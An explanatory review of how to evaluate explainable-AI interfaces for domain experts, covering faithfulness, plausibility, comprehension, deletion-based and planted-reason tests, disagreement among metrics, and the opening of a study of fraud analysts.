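# Evaluating interactive AI explanation interfaces with domain experts: faithfulness and comprehension

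## What an explanation interface shows, and what there is to evaluate

Many of the machine learning models that banks and hospitals use are too complicated for a person to read. A neural network can contain millions of learned numbers, and seeing them would not show a doctor or loan officer why a particular case got its score. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that works on making such outputs understandable. Many of its methods produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the model is trained. An explanation interface is the screen, dashboard or chat through which a person sees these explanations and asks for more. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on such interfaces. Health care was the most common field of use, followed by finance, and the most common intended users were domain experts, people who do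 the real task for a living.

An explanation interface can fail in several ways. The explanation may misdescribe the model. The expert may misread a correct explanation, or understand it but struggle with the controls. An expert who has none of these problems may still make the same decisions as before. Each failure needs its own test, because passing one test is little evidence of passing the others.

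### One refused loan

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank's model turns her down. The type of explanation the interface offers determines what she or the loan officer can learn about the refusal.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, calculates these contributions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a payout among players according to what each adds. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's average score and its score for this applicant. Suppose the average is 0.55 and her score is 0.38. SHAP might assign −0.20 to her balance, +0.05 to her income and −0.02 to her age, since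 0.55 − 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.38. The loan officer would see three bars, with the longest pointing down. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behavior on inputs close to this applicant's and takes the contributions from the simple model. Neither method's bar for the balance shows how much money would have changed the outcome.

A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would have led to a different output. Here, the bank tells the applicant she would get the loan if her balance were $14,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the general form: the model returned score p because certain variables had values v₁, v₂ and so on; had they been v₁′, v₂′ instead, with all other variables constant, it would have returned p′. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but there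 are usually several, and the smallest change may be useless to the applicant if she cannot make it. Producing a counterfactual requires knowing how the model's output depends on the facts about her, but not how the model works internally.

Saliency maps do for images and text roughly what SHAP does for a table. They shade the pixels or words that mattered most to the output. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) groups them with LIME and SHAP for this reason. A saliency map wouldn't be useful for a model that takes only three numbers as input, but if the bank's model also read a scanned payslip, the map would show which part of the payslip mattered most.

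The same IBM paper also shows why a bank might want more than one type of explanation. In its example, a loan officer checks the model's recommendation to approve an applicant called Alice by looking at similar people whose loans the bank also approved. This example-based explanation suits someone who already thinks in terms of past cases, but the officer still has to work out which similarities mattered. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change. The types of explanation described so far are all local, meaning that they concern a single prediction. An executive wants a global explanation, which covers the model's behavior as a whole.

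With a what-if slider, the user changes a value and runs the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built at Google that lets a user edit any value of a case and see the new prediction, with the closest counterfactual displayed alongside. The result is the model's real output for the edited case, so it involves no approximation, but users see results only for the values they thought of trying.

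A dashboard puts several of these methods on one screen. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built one for loan decisions with five tabs: SHAP, a counterfactual, a what-if form, the path through a decision tree, and a partial dependence plot, which shows how the prediction generally changes as one input varies. Users of such a dashboard need to know which tab answers their question. The chat interfaces in the same study were meant to remove that need. One offered ready-made questions as buttons, such as which features mattered most for the current prediction, and displayed the output of the matching method. Another used a large language model, which accepted typed questions, chose a method and explained the result in prose. The prose is convenient, but writing it adds a step that can misrepresent the model being explained. The explanation can be even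 less faithful when a person asks a language model why it gave its own answer, because the reply, called a self-explanation, is generated like any other text, and no separate method has computed it from the model's workings.

### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Comprehension is whether a person draws correct conclusions from the explanation, both about the explanation itself and about the model. Usability is how easily and efficiently a person can do what they want with the interface.

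In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It produces sentences that resemble good explanations, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to what the model did. They then imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, this "may be the worst-case scenario". The judge's belief has legal consequences for the defendant, and because the explanation is convincing, the judge has no particular reason to look further.

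| | Convinces the expert | Does not convince the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The expert believes a correct account of the model and can act on it. | The expert dismisses a correct account, and perhaps a sound prediction along with it. |
| Unfaithful | The expert believes an incorrect account and sees no reason to check it. This is the judge's position. | The expert dismisses an incorrect account. This costs time but leaves no false belief about the model. |

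A faithful explanation can still be useful when it fails to convince. If the bank's model relies on the applicant's postcode, a faithful attribution will look absurd to a loan officer, but the fault is in the model. Exposing such faults is one of the better reasons to have explanations.

There are less useful ways to end up in that cell. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second component makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers commonly accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the position of the highlight or the number of commas in it, and the predictor could learn to decode it. To test whether this was possible in practice,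 they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For one system working on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The pattern therefore contained information that the predictor could have used, though this does not prove that it did. A person looking at such a highlight might see a random scatter of words and lose confidence in a reasonable prediction.

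The table's two rows are a simplification. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can differ between tasks and even between individual inputs.

People can misunderstand an explanation even when it is correct. The refused applicant might reason that if her income rises to $55,000 she can save $5,000 a year, reach $14,000 by the age of 34 and apply again. The counterfactual does not support this plan. It describes someone aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and savings of $14,000, and doesn't show what the model would decide two years and one pay rise later, or even if only her savings were higher. Her plan may well work if the model has a smooth boundary between approval and refusal, but a random forest, which combines many decision trees, can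 have a jagged one. Günther and colleagues trained a single decision tree on German credit data and worked out how much an applicant's details could vary before one of its counterfactuals stopped holding. The advice to raise savings to 100 marks held as long as the applicant did not open a checking account, a condition that an applicant could not infer from the advice.

Usability is separate from faithfulness and comprehension. An applicant can use a clearly labeled, responsive slider and still leave convinced that every balance above $14,000 is enough, because she tried two of them. A faithful explanation may go unread if users have to go through four menus to reach it.

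These terms are used differently across the literature. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) also classify explanations by both faithfulness and plausibility, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive its user. Their abstract describes plausibility as how convincing the explanation seems, but the body of the paper defines it as how far the explanation agrees with the user's understanding of how the model works. An explanation that at first contradicts an engineer's understanding but then convinces the engineer is plausible by the first definition, though it initially fails the second. Other authors call plausibility "persuasiveness", and faithfulness also has other names, including "fidelity" and "descriptive accuracy".

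### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher compares methods on a computed proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. This requires few resources, is easy to repeat, and suits methods that are not yet mature or settings where experiments on people would be unethical. It can show that one method beats another on the chosen measure, but studies with people must already have established that the measure matters. Computed tests of faithfulness, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, are also functionally grounded.

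In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the loan, they would look at the applicant's details and her SHAP bars and predict whether the model approves. In a third task, they might say what would have to change for the model to approve. Picking the better explanation measures plausibility, while the two prediction tasks come much closer to measuring comprehension. Lay participants are easier and cheaper to recruit than professionals, so samples can be larger, and researchers can control conditions such as time pressure. However, the results are about people in general, and an experienced loan officer may read the same bars quite differently.

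In application-grounded evaluation, real experts see the explanation while doing the real task or a shortened part of it. For example, doctors might see it while diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation from another human helps. This is the most expensive kind of study and the only one that directly tests whether the system serves its purpose.

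Better user performance with an explanation does not establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they follow the model more often when it is right and perform better, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its output. A trial with experts would be judged a success, but the experts would come away with false beliefs about the model.

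Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking experts whether an explanation is faithful does not help either, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right when experts only look at the explanation. It is less convincing when they have a what-if control, because they can change an input that the explanation ranks as decisive and see whether the output changes, though they are then running a test rather than giving an opinion. The top level of evaluation therefore does not make the two below it unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels to inform one another, with real tasks determining what simplified tasks must preserve, and computed measures justified by how well they track performance in real use.

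### How often people take part

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many papers in the field test their explanations on people. They spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of scholarly work that includes preprints. The search covered the titles and abstracts of English-language papers, excluding reviews. It found 18,254 papers that used the term "XAI" or had a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". A narrower search kept the 253 in which "human", "user" or "end-user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these by hand. They found a human evaluation in 128 and none in 109, and excluded the other 16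 as off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254. In an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh recalls expecting 40%, or 30% at the pessimistic end.

The 0.7% is a lower bound, and possibly a very low one, because nobody on the team scored the other 18,001 papers. The narrower search did not include the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study with radiologists" but none of the listed phrases, along with every paper that described its experiment only in the body. Suh and colleagues note that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the figure would be only 7%. But they also cite a 2023 survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five evaluated with users, nearly thirty times the 0.7% rate. The two sets of papers differ, so the rates need not match, but the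 gap suggests that a factor of ten may be too small. The denominator is also broad, since it includes work that uses explanations for scientific discovery and was never meant for a user to test.

In the same paper, 109 of the on-topic papers (46%) contained no human evaluation, although their titles or abstracts used its vocabulary. This figure, which comes from a check of each paper by three people, deserves more weight. Some of the 109 described their methods as explainable by design and therefore not needing a test. Others compared their output with labels that people had supplied earlier, without showing anyone an explanation. Even the papers counted as having a human evaluation ranged from careful experiments to a single question put to a few students.

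When researchers involve people, they mostly ask about attitudes and how easy the explanations are to understand and use. Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed 146 papers, all with a user study, and found that the most common measures were trust (33 papers), understandability (30) and usability (24), while 14 papers measured task performance. Faithfulness is not among the fourteen most frequent measures. That is partly reasonable, since a user study is the wrong way to measure faithfulness, but a convincing explanation would raise trust even if it were unfaithful.

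## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk from three findings, a, b and c, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

risk = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0c

A patient has all three findings, so the model's output is 0.9. One explanation lists a and b as the main reasons, and another lists c and b. The second looks better to clinicians because they know c as a warning sign and would expect to see it. But the model does not use c, so their approval would show only that the second explanation is plausible.

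A real model is harder to read than this formula, so researchers test by experiment whether the explanation matches it. They change the input, or sometimes the model, and check whether the results fit the explanation. These tests take computing time and access to the model, but no clinicians. Running them first saves the experts' time and makes later studies easier to interpret. If clinicians make worse decisions with an untested explanation, the researcher cannot tell whether they misread it or understood it correctly but were given wrong information about the model.

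Having experts write down the "correct" explanation in advance does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against it because a model has reasons for its wrong predictions too, and an expert's answer describes what the model should have used. The practice is still common. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. To check the explanations, 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3% had used quantitative metrics (respondents could give several answers), while 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

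### Deleting and keeping the named inputs

The simplest tests delete either the inputs named in an explanation or all the other inputs. Jay DeYoung and colleagues turned these tests into two measures in 2020. Let R be the named inputs, s(x) the model's score for the full case, s(x without R) its score after deleting R, and s(R only) its score when only R remains.

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

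Sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(R only)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's prediction depends on the named inputs, and a low sufficiency gap, because it depends on little else. Most papers call the second measure "sufficiency", which is confusing because lower is better. For the patient above, deleting a finding means setting it to 0.

| Findings named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency gap |
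|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| c and b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The explanation that clinicians would expect scores worse on both measures. Its comprehensiveness of 0.3, which might look respectable on its own because b does matter, is below the random baseline. The three possible pairs of findings score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so a pair drawn at random would average 0.53. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) points out that a negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident after its supposedly most important inputs were removed.

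An explanation that names all three findings gets 0.8 and 0, the same scores as the one that names only a and b, even though it includes a finding the model ignores. The scores are therefore fair to compare only between explanations of equal length. DeYoung's team also averaged the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words in a text to the top 50%.

### Testing the order and the numbers

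A feature attribution also ranks the inputs, and deletion and insertion curves test that ranking. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and records the model's score after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty case and restores the inputs in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

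| Ranking | Deletion curve | Insertion curve | Insertion area minus deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 |
| c, b, a | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | −0.33 |

The last column gives the difference between the two areas under the curves, calculated with straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores saliency maps with this difference, setting deleted pixels to zero and inserting pixels into a blurred copy of the image.

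Some researchers draw a second deletion curve by removing the least relevant inputs first. This curve should stay high for as long as possible. *A User Interface for Explaining Machine Learning Model Explanations* (Kadir, Selim and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface for image classifiers that includes both curves. A slider removes a chosen share of the most or least relevant pixels, and the user sees what the model then predicts. In the paper's example, removing pixels around a car's number plate changed the prediction from "automobile" to "cat". The slider lets an expert check one explanation, but judging the explanation method requires many images.

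If the interface prints a number beside each input, the numbers need a test as well. Infidelity compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the change made to the input, and φ·I is the predicted fall in the score. If the researcher deletes each finding in turn, attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 for a, b and c predict every fall exactly, so their infidelity is 0. An explanation that swaps the values for a and c is wrong by 0.5 for each of those two findings, so its infidelity is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.17.

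A related metric, faithfulness correlation, deletes random groups of inputs and correlates the total attribution of each group with the fall in score. The faithfulness estimate, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses, also compares attributions with changes in the prediction and runs from −1 to 1. Correlations don't depend on scale, so attributions of 5, 3 and 0 would get a perfect correlation for this patient even though they are ten times too large. That is acceptable for an interface that shows only a ranking, but a clinician who reads "+0.5 risk" needs the number to be right.

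### When inputs are redundant

Now suppose that the model needs only one of the first two findings:

risk = 0.1 + 0.8 max(a, b)

The patient with all three findings still has a risk of 0.9. Deleting only finding a or only finding b doesn't change the risk, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. An explanation that names only finding a therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as one that names only finding c, which the model ignores. Infidelity can be even more misleading. If the researcher deletes one finding at a time, attributions of zero for all three findings get a perfect score of 0. The Shapley values, which divide the credit equally and give 0.4 each to findings a and b, get a worse score of 0.11.

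Testing each input separately works only if the inputs contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind faithfulness tests, but say they do not necessarily endorse it. Redundancy is likely in medicine, where two findings often reflect the same disease. The sufficiency gap helps in this example, because keeping only input a leaves the score at 0.9 (a gap of 0), while keeping only input c lowers it to 0.1 (a gap of 0.8). Deleting a and b together also reveals the dependence, because the score falls by 0.8. But a model with 40 inputs has more than a trillion possible groups, so researchers have to sample them or use medical knowledge to choose inputs that belong together. Some explanations show groups directly, such as the highlights described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which score pairs of words or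 phrases because scores for single words miss their joint effect.

Inputs that matter only in combination cause the opposite problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a refused applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each half of the combination, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

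American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and official guidance requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Shanklin and colleagues show that this requirement does not determine which two reasons belong in the notice. The Shapley list is right if "principal" means the factors most responsible for the score, but wrong if it means the factors whose correction would help most.

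### Checking a simpler stand-in model

Some explanations are themselves small models, such as a short decision tree that approximates a neural network. They are usually tested by fidelity, the share of cases in which the small model and the original make the same decision. Fidelity is easy to compute, but a high value can mislead. If a fraud model approves 98% of transactions, a tree that approves every transaction has 98% fidelity but doesn't show how the model detects fraud.

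A perfect fit can also mislead. Suppose every patient in the hospital's records has either both findings a and c or neither. The stand-in "risk = 0.1 + 0.5c + 0.3b" then matches the first model on every patient, although it contains the error that the deletion test exposed. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue more generally, in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, that reproducing a model's output does not show that an explanation reflects how the model decides. To tell the two formulas apart, the researcher has to invent a patient with a but not c. The model gives this patient a risk 0.5 higher than the stand-in does. Researchers should therefore measure fidelity on deliberately altered cases as well as on ordinary records.

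### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a minimal test of whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A saliency map that depends on the model's learning should then change. Some maps did, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same while the higher layers were scrambled. Those maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector would.

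The equivalent test for the risk model replaces the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0 with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the method still names c and b whatever the weights are, it is not explaining the model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong each time. The test also requires access to the weights, which a hospital may not have if it buys its model from a company.

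### Planting a known reason

The tests so far infer the model's reasons from its behavior. Researchers can instead build a case in which they already know the reason. To test a scan classifier, they could add a small marker to some training images and relabel those images, so that the model learns to follow the marker. A faithful saliency map for a marked scan should then highlight the marker. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to explanations that point to influential training examples. It adds a 3-by-3 grid of black and white pixels to the corner of some training images and changes their labels, then checks whether the explanation of a marked test image retrieves the altered training images. One of its methods retrieved them almost perfectly.

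Planting a reason in the data does not guarantee that the model uses it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti distinguish the features that determined the labels from those that influence the model, and an explanation should match the second. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables in which some columns are pure noise and measures how much of the attribution falls on those columns. It excludes cases that the model got wrong, because the known answer describes the data and the model may have used different features to reach its mistake. This exclusion is sensible, but it leaves out the cases where an expert most needs an accurate explanation.

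Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti avoid the problem by measuring the true importance on the trained model itself. They built on an earlier data set of artificial birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, feet and wings. The test removes a part and measures the effect. Because the training images include birds with parts missing, the model has already seen such birds. The team extended the idea to silhouettes, time series and tables, and compared nine explanation methods with the measured importance on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

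For silhouettes, no method had a similarity score above 0.38. For a table with three columns, the model's gradient (its sensitivity to very small changes in each input) scored 0.98, against 0.60 for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and 0.56 for LIME. The gradient had a large advantage because the researchers defined true importance as the effect of lowering an input by one step out of a hundred, which is almost what a gradient measures. KernelSHAP and LIME scored lower partly because they compared each input with zero instead. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure used. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes (0.29) but the highest score (0.93) on a second measure, which checks whether a map ranks important pixels above random ones.

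Planted tests can expose a bad explanation method, but a good result may not carry over to real data. A marker planted in a corner is small, separate from everything else and decisive, while a hospital model may combine dozens of weak signals. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of such tests for attribution methods, argues for using them anyway because, without a known answer, metrics usually give only a rough ranking of methods and don't measure how good each one is.

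### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can also test fidelity metrics on models whose correct explanations are known. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024; journal version 2025), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover used decision trees, because anyone can follow a tree's path to its prediction. They trained one tree on pictures of circles, squares and crosses against a black background, and another on similar pictures with textured backgrounds. For each of 2,000 test images per tree, they took the pixels on the tree's path as the explanation and scored it with four metrics.

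| Metric | Value expected by the researchers | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The researchers concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use. Part of this conclusion is too strong, because region perturbation, the average fall in the score as a deletion curve proceeds, depends on how far the model's output can fall. For the risk model, the faithful ranking a, b, c produces falls of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of 0.53, and no other ranking gives a higher average. A value of 0.22 could therefore be close to the maximum for those trees. The trees' explanations are also less certain than they seem, because the path determines which pixels mattered, but the researchers had to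 choose a formula for how much each one mattered, and both correlations depend on that formula.

The difference between the two backgrounds is harder to dismiss. Faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one, even though both sets of explanations came straight from the trees. The researchers attribute the drop to the black patches left by deletion, which blend into a black background but make a textured image unlike anything the tree saw in training.

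### Unnatural inputs

The most common objection to deletion tests is that the model may react to the deletion itself. When a researcher blanks out part of a scan, the model may respond to the strange blank area, and the fall in its score is then weak evidence of how much it relied on the missing tissue. Tables have the same problem, because although a finding can be absent, no patient has a blood pressure of zero. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If the researcher blanks out exactly the area a bird covers, the model can still recognize the bird's outline.

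ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with this by changing the model. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a fixed value throughout the data, retrained the model, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new model was trained on images with these gaps, they no longer fall outside its training data. Kadir and colleagues note that retraining takes a lot of computation. ROAR also tests the new model instead of the original. If a and c always occur together in the hospital's patients, a model retrained without a can use c instead and lose no accuracy. The test would then suggest that a was unimportant, although the original model relied on it.

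Yao Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022. It keeps the original model and fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. According to Kadir and colleagues, this reduces the information that leaks through the shape of the gap and gives consistent results whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. ROAD is more practical for a finished model, though the filled-in values are still guesses. Training on incomplete cases, as with the artificial birds, is cleaner, but only the model's developer can do it.

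For tables, the researcher can replace a value with one from a real reference case, so the explanation depends partly on which case is chosen. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares refused applicants with an approved profile. In the bank's example, the profile is at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an applicant just above the approval line is a better reference, because the refusal notice should show where the application fell short of the standard. Any deletion test is worth repeating with a second replacement. If a different explanation then comes out better, the result depends on the replacement and is weak evidence about the model.

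### Disagreement among metrics and among methods

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes a 2020 study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another. The method that came first on one metric often came last on another. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this can happen even without noise or unnatural inputs. They built a model with four inputs that gave a score of 20 for the case to be explained, then applied three metrics to three explanations of that score.

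| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first gives exactly how much the score falls when each input is deleted alone, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only its top two inputs leaves a score of 1 out of 20, because in this model those two add little to the score without the others. Removing the third explanation's top two inputs lowers the score more than removing any other pair.

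*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the common response of using several metrics and reporting where their results conflict. This is better than relying on one metric, but it leaves the reader with conflicting results and lets a developer emphasize the most flattering ones. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the results conflict because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A highlight can mean that the model needed the highlighted words or that those words were enough, and each meaning has its own test. An evaluator should therefore decide what the interface will lead experts to believe and choose the metric that tests that belief before seeing any scores. The other metrics are still worth reporting to warn readers about what the explanation does not support.

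Explanation methods also disagree with each other, and the same reasoning explains much of this disagreement. With the redundant findings, deleting one at a time gives a and b no credit, while the Shapley value gives them 0.4 each. Both calculations are correct, because deletion measures what happens if a finding is removed from this patient's record, while the Shapley value divides the credit for the whole score. If an interface labels either result "importance", experts may assume whichever meaning they had in mind. Other disagreements are harder to justify. LIME's explanations, for instance, depend on how large a neighborhood it samples around the case, and Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that nobody has specified what this setting is supposed to mean for the explanation.

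In practice, people often choose an explanation method for convenience. In their survey, 70.6% of respondents had used feature attribution, spread across 16 techniques. The main reasons for choosing a method were easy implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%), ahead of rigorous research (29.4%). When two methods disagree, showing both to a few clinicians and keeping the one they prefer selects for plausibility, and here it would choose c and b.

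### The case for foundations

In a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that these problems all arose because the field developed methods before defining what they were for. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. The percentages are therefore approximate, and they reflect what papers claim rather than how well the tests were done, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too large for such errors to explain.

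The paper calls for precise definitions, claims that an experiment could refute, and metrics shown to predict success at a specific task. It offers counterfactual explanations as a good example, because finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is a clear goal that anyone can check. It also considers the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. It answers that rising accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks. The metric results above support this argument, since researchers cannot tell whether a new method is an improvement if the answer depends on which metric they use.

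It is less clear what the foundations should look like. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the project, Srinivas (2026), one of its lead authors, hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image collection that became the standard measure of progress in computer vision. The position paper does not ask for a universal benchmark for studies with people, and Shanklin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that one faithfulness score could serve every purpose. Their approach is more useful for evaluating a particular interface, because a loan officer and a model developer can need different facts about the same prediction.

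### Choosing tests for each type of explanation

The tests should cover what the expert will see. If a method computes 40 attributions but the screen shows only the top three, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests should cover those three. Average scores can hide failures on individual cases, so it makes sense to test each case chosen for the expert study.

| Explanation | What an expert may conclude | Tests to run |
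|---|---|---|
| Attribution with numbers | This input moved the score by this much. | Infidelity, deleting single inputs and groups |
| Ranking, highlight or saliency map | The model relied mainly on these inputs. | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency against a random choice of equal size; both curves; weight randomization |
| Simpler stand-in model | The model decides by these rules. | Agreement on ordinary and deliberately altered cases |
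| Counterfactual | This change would alter the output. | Run the model on the changed case; search for smaller changes |
| Influential training examples | The model learned this from these cases. | Retrieval of planted examples; retraining without the cases |
| Prototype | The model matched this part to that example. | Remove the matched part, then an unrelated part |

Language models' self-explanations do not fit into this table and need their own tests, because free text seldom specifies which inputs to delete.

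Counterfactuals are the easiest type to check. Suppose the hospital calls a risk above 0.5 high. In the first model, removing a lowers the patient's risk from 0.9 to 0.4, so "without a, the risk would not be high" is correct. The same statement about b is false because the risk would still be 0.6. In the redundant model, only removing both a and b changes the result, so a correct counterfactual reveals the redundancy that single deletions miss. If the interface presents its counterfactual as the smallest change that alters the result, the evaluator should also search for smaller ones.

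Prototype models classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, such as the edge of a lesion in an earlier scan. Developers often call these models interpretable by design because the comparison is part of the model's own calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such descriptions are only claims until tested. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. If a prototype explanation is faithful, removing the matched edge should lower both the similarity and the score for the predicted class, and removing an unrelated area of the same size should have little effect. The evaluator can also alter the scan in ways a radiologist would ignore, such as slight compression. If the match disappears, the model is comparing something other than the edge the radiologist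 sees.

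## Choosing the experts, the task and the comparison

The tests so far show whether an explanation describes the model. Testing whether it helps people do their jobs requires an experiment with those people, and the result can depend heavily on its design. Two studies of fraud analysts, for example, used the same kind of work and the same explanation methods, and each had three professional analysts. In the first, explanations appeared to restore some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the model's score, but the second found no benefit.

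### The first fraud study

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on a fraud model already in use at an online retailer. The model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts accept or decline the payments whose scores are inconclusive. The researchers selected 1,300 such payments from November 2019 so that half were fraudulent. They could do this because records already showed which payments had turned out to be fraud.

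The analysts first reviewed payments with only the transaction details on screen. In a second stage they also saw the model's score, and in a third they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. The screen listed the six features with the largest contributions in plain language, with green for features that lowered the risk and red for those that raised it. All three explainers used this format, so any difference between them came from their content.

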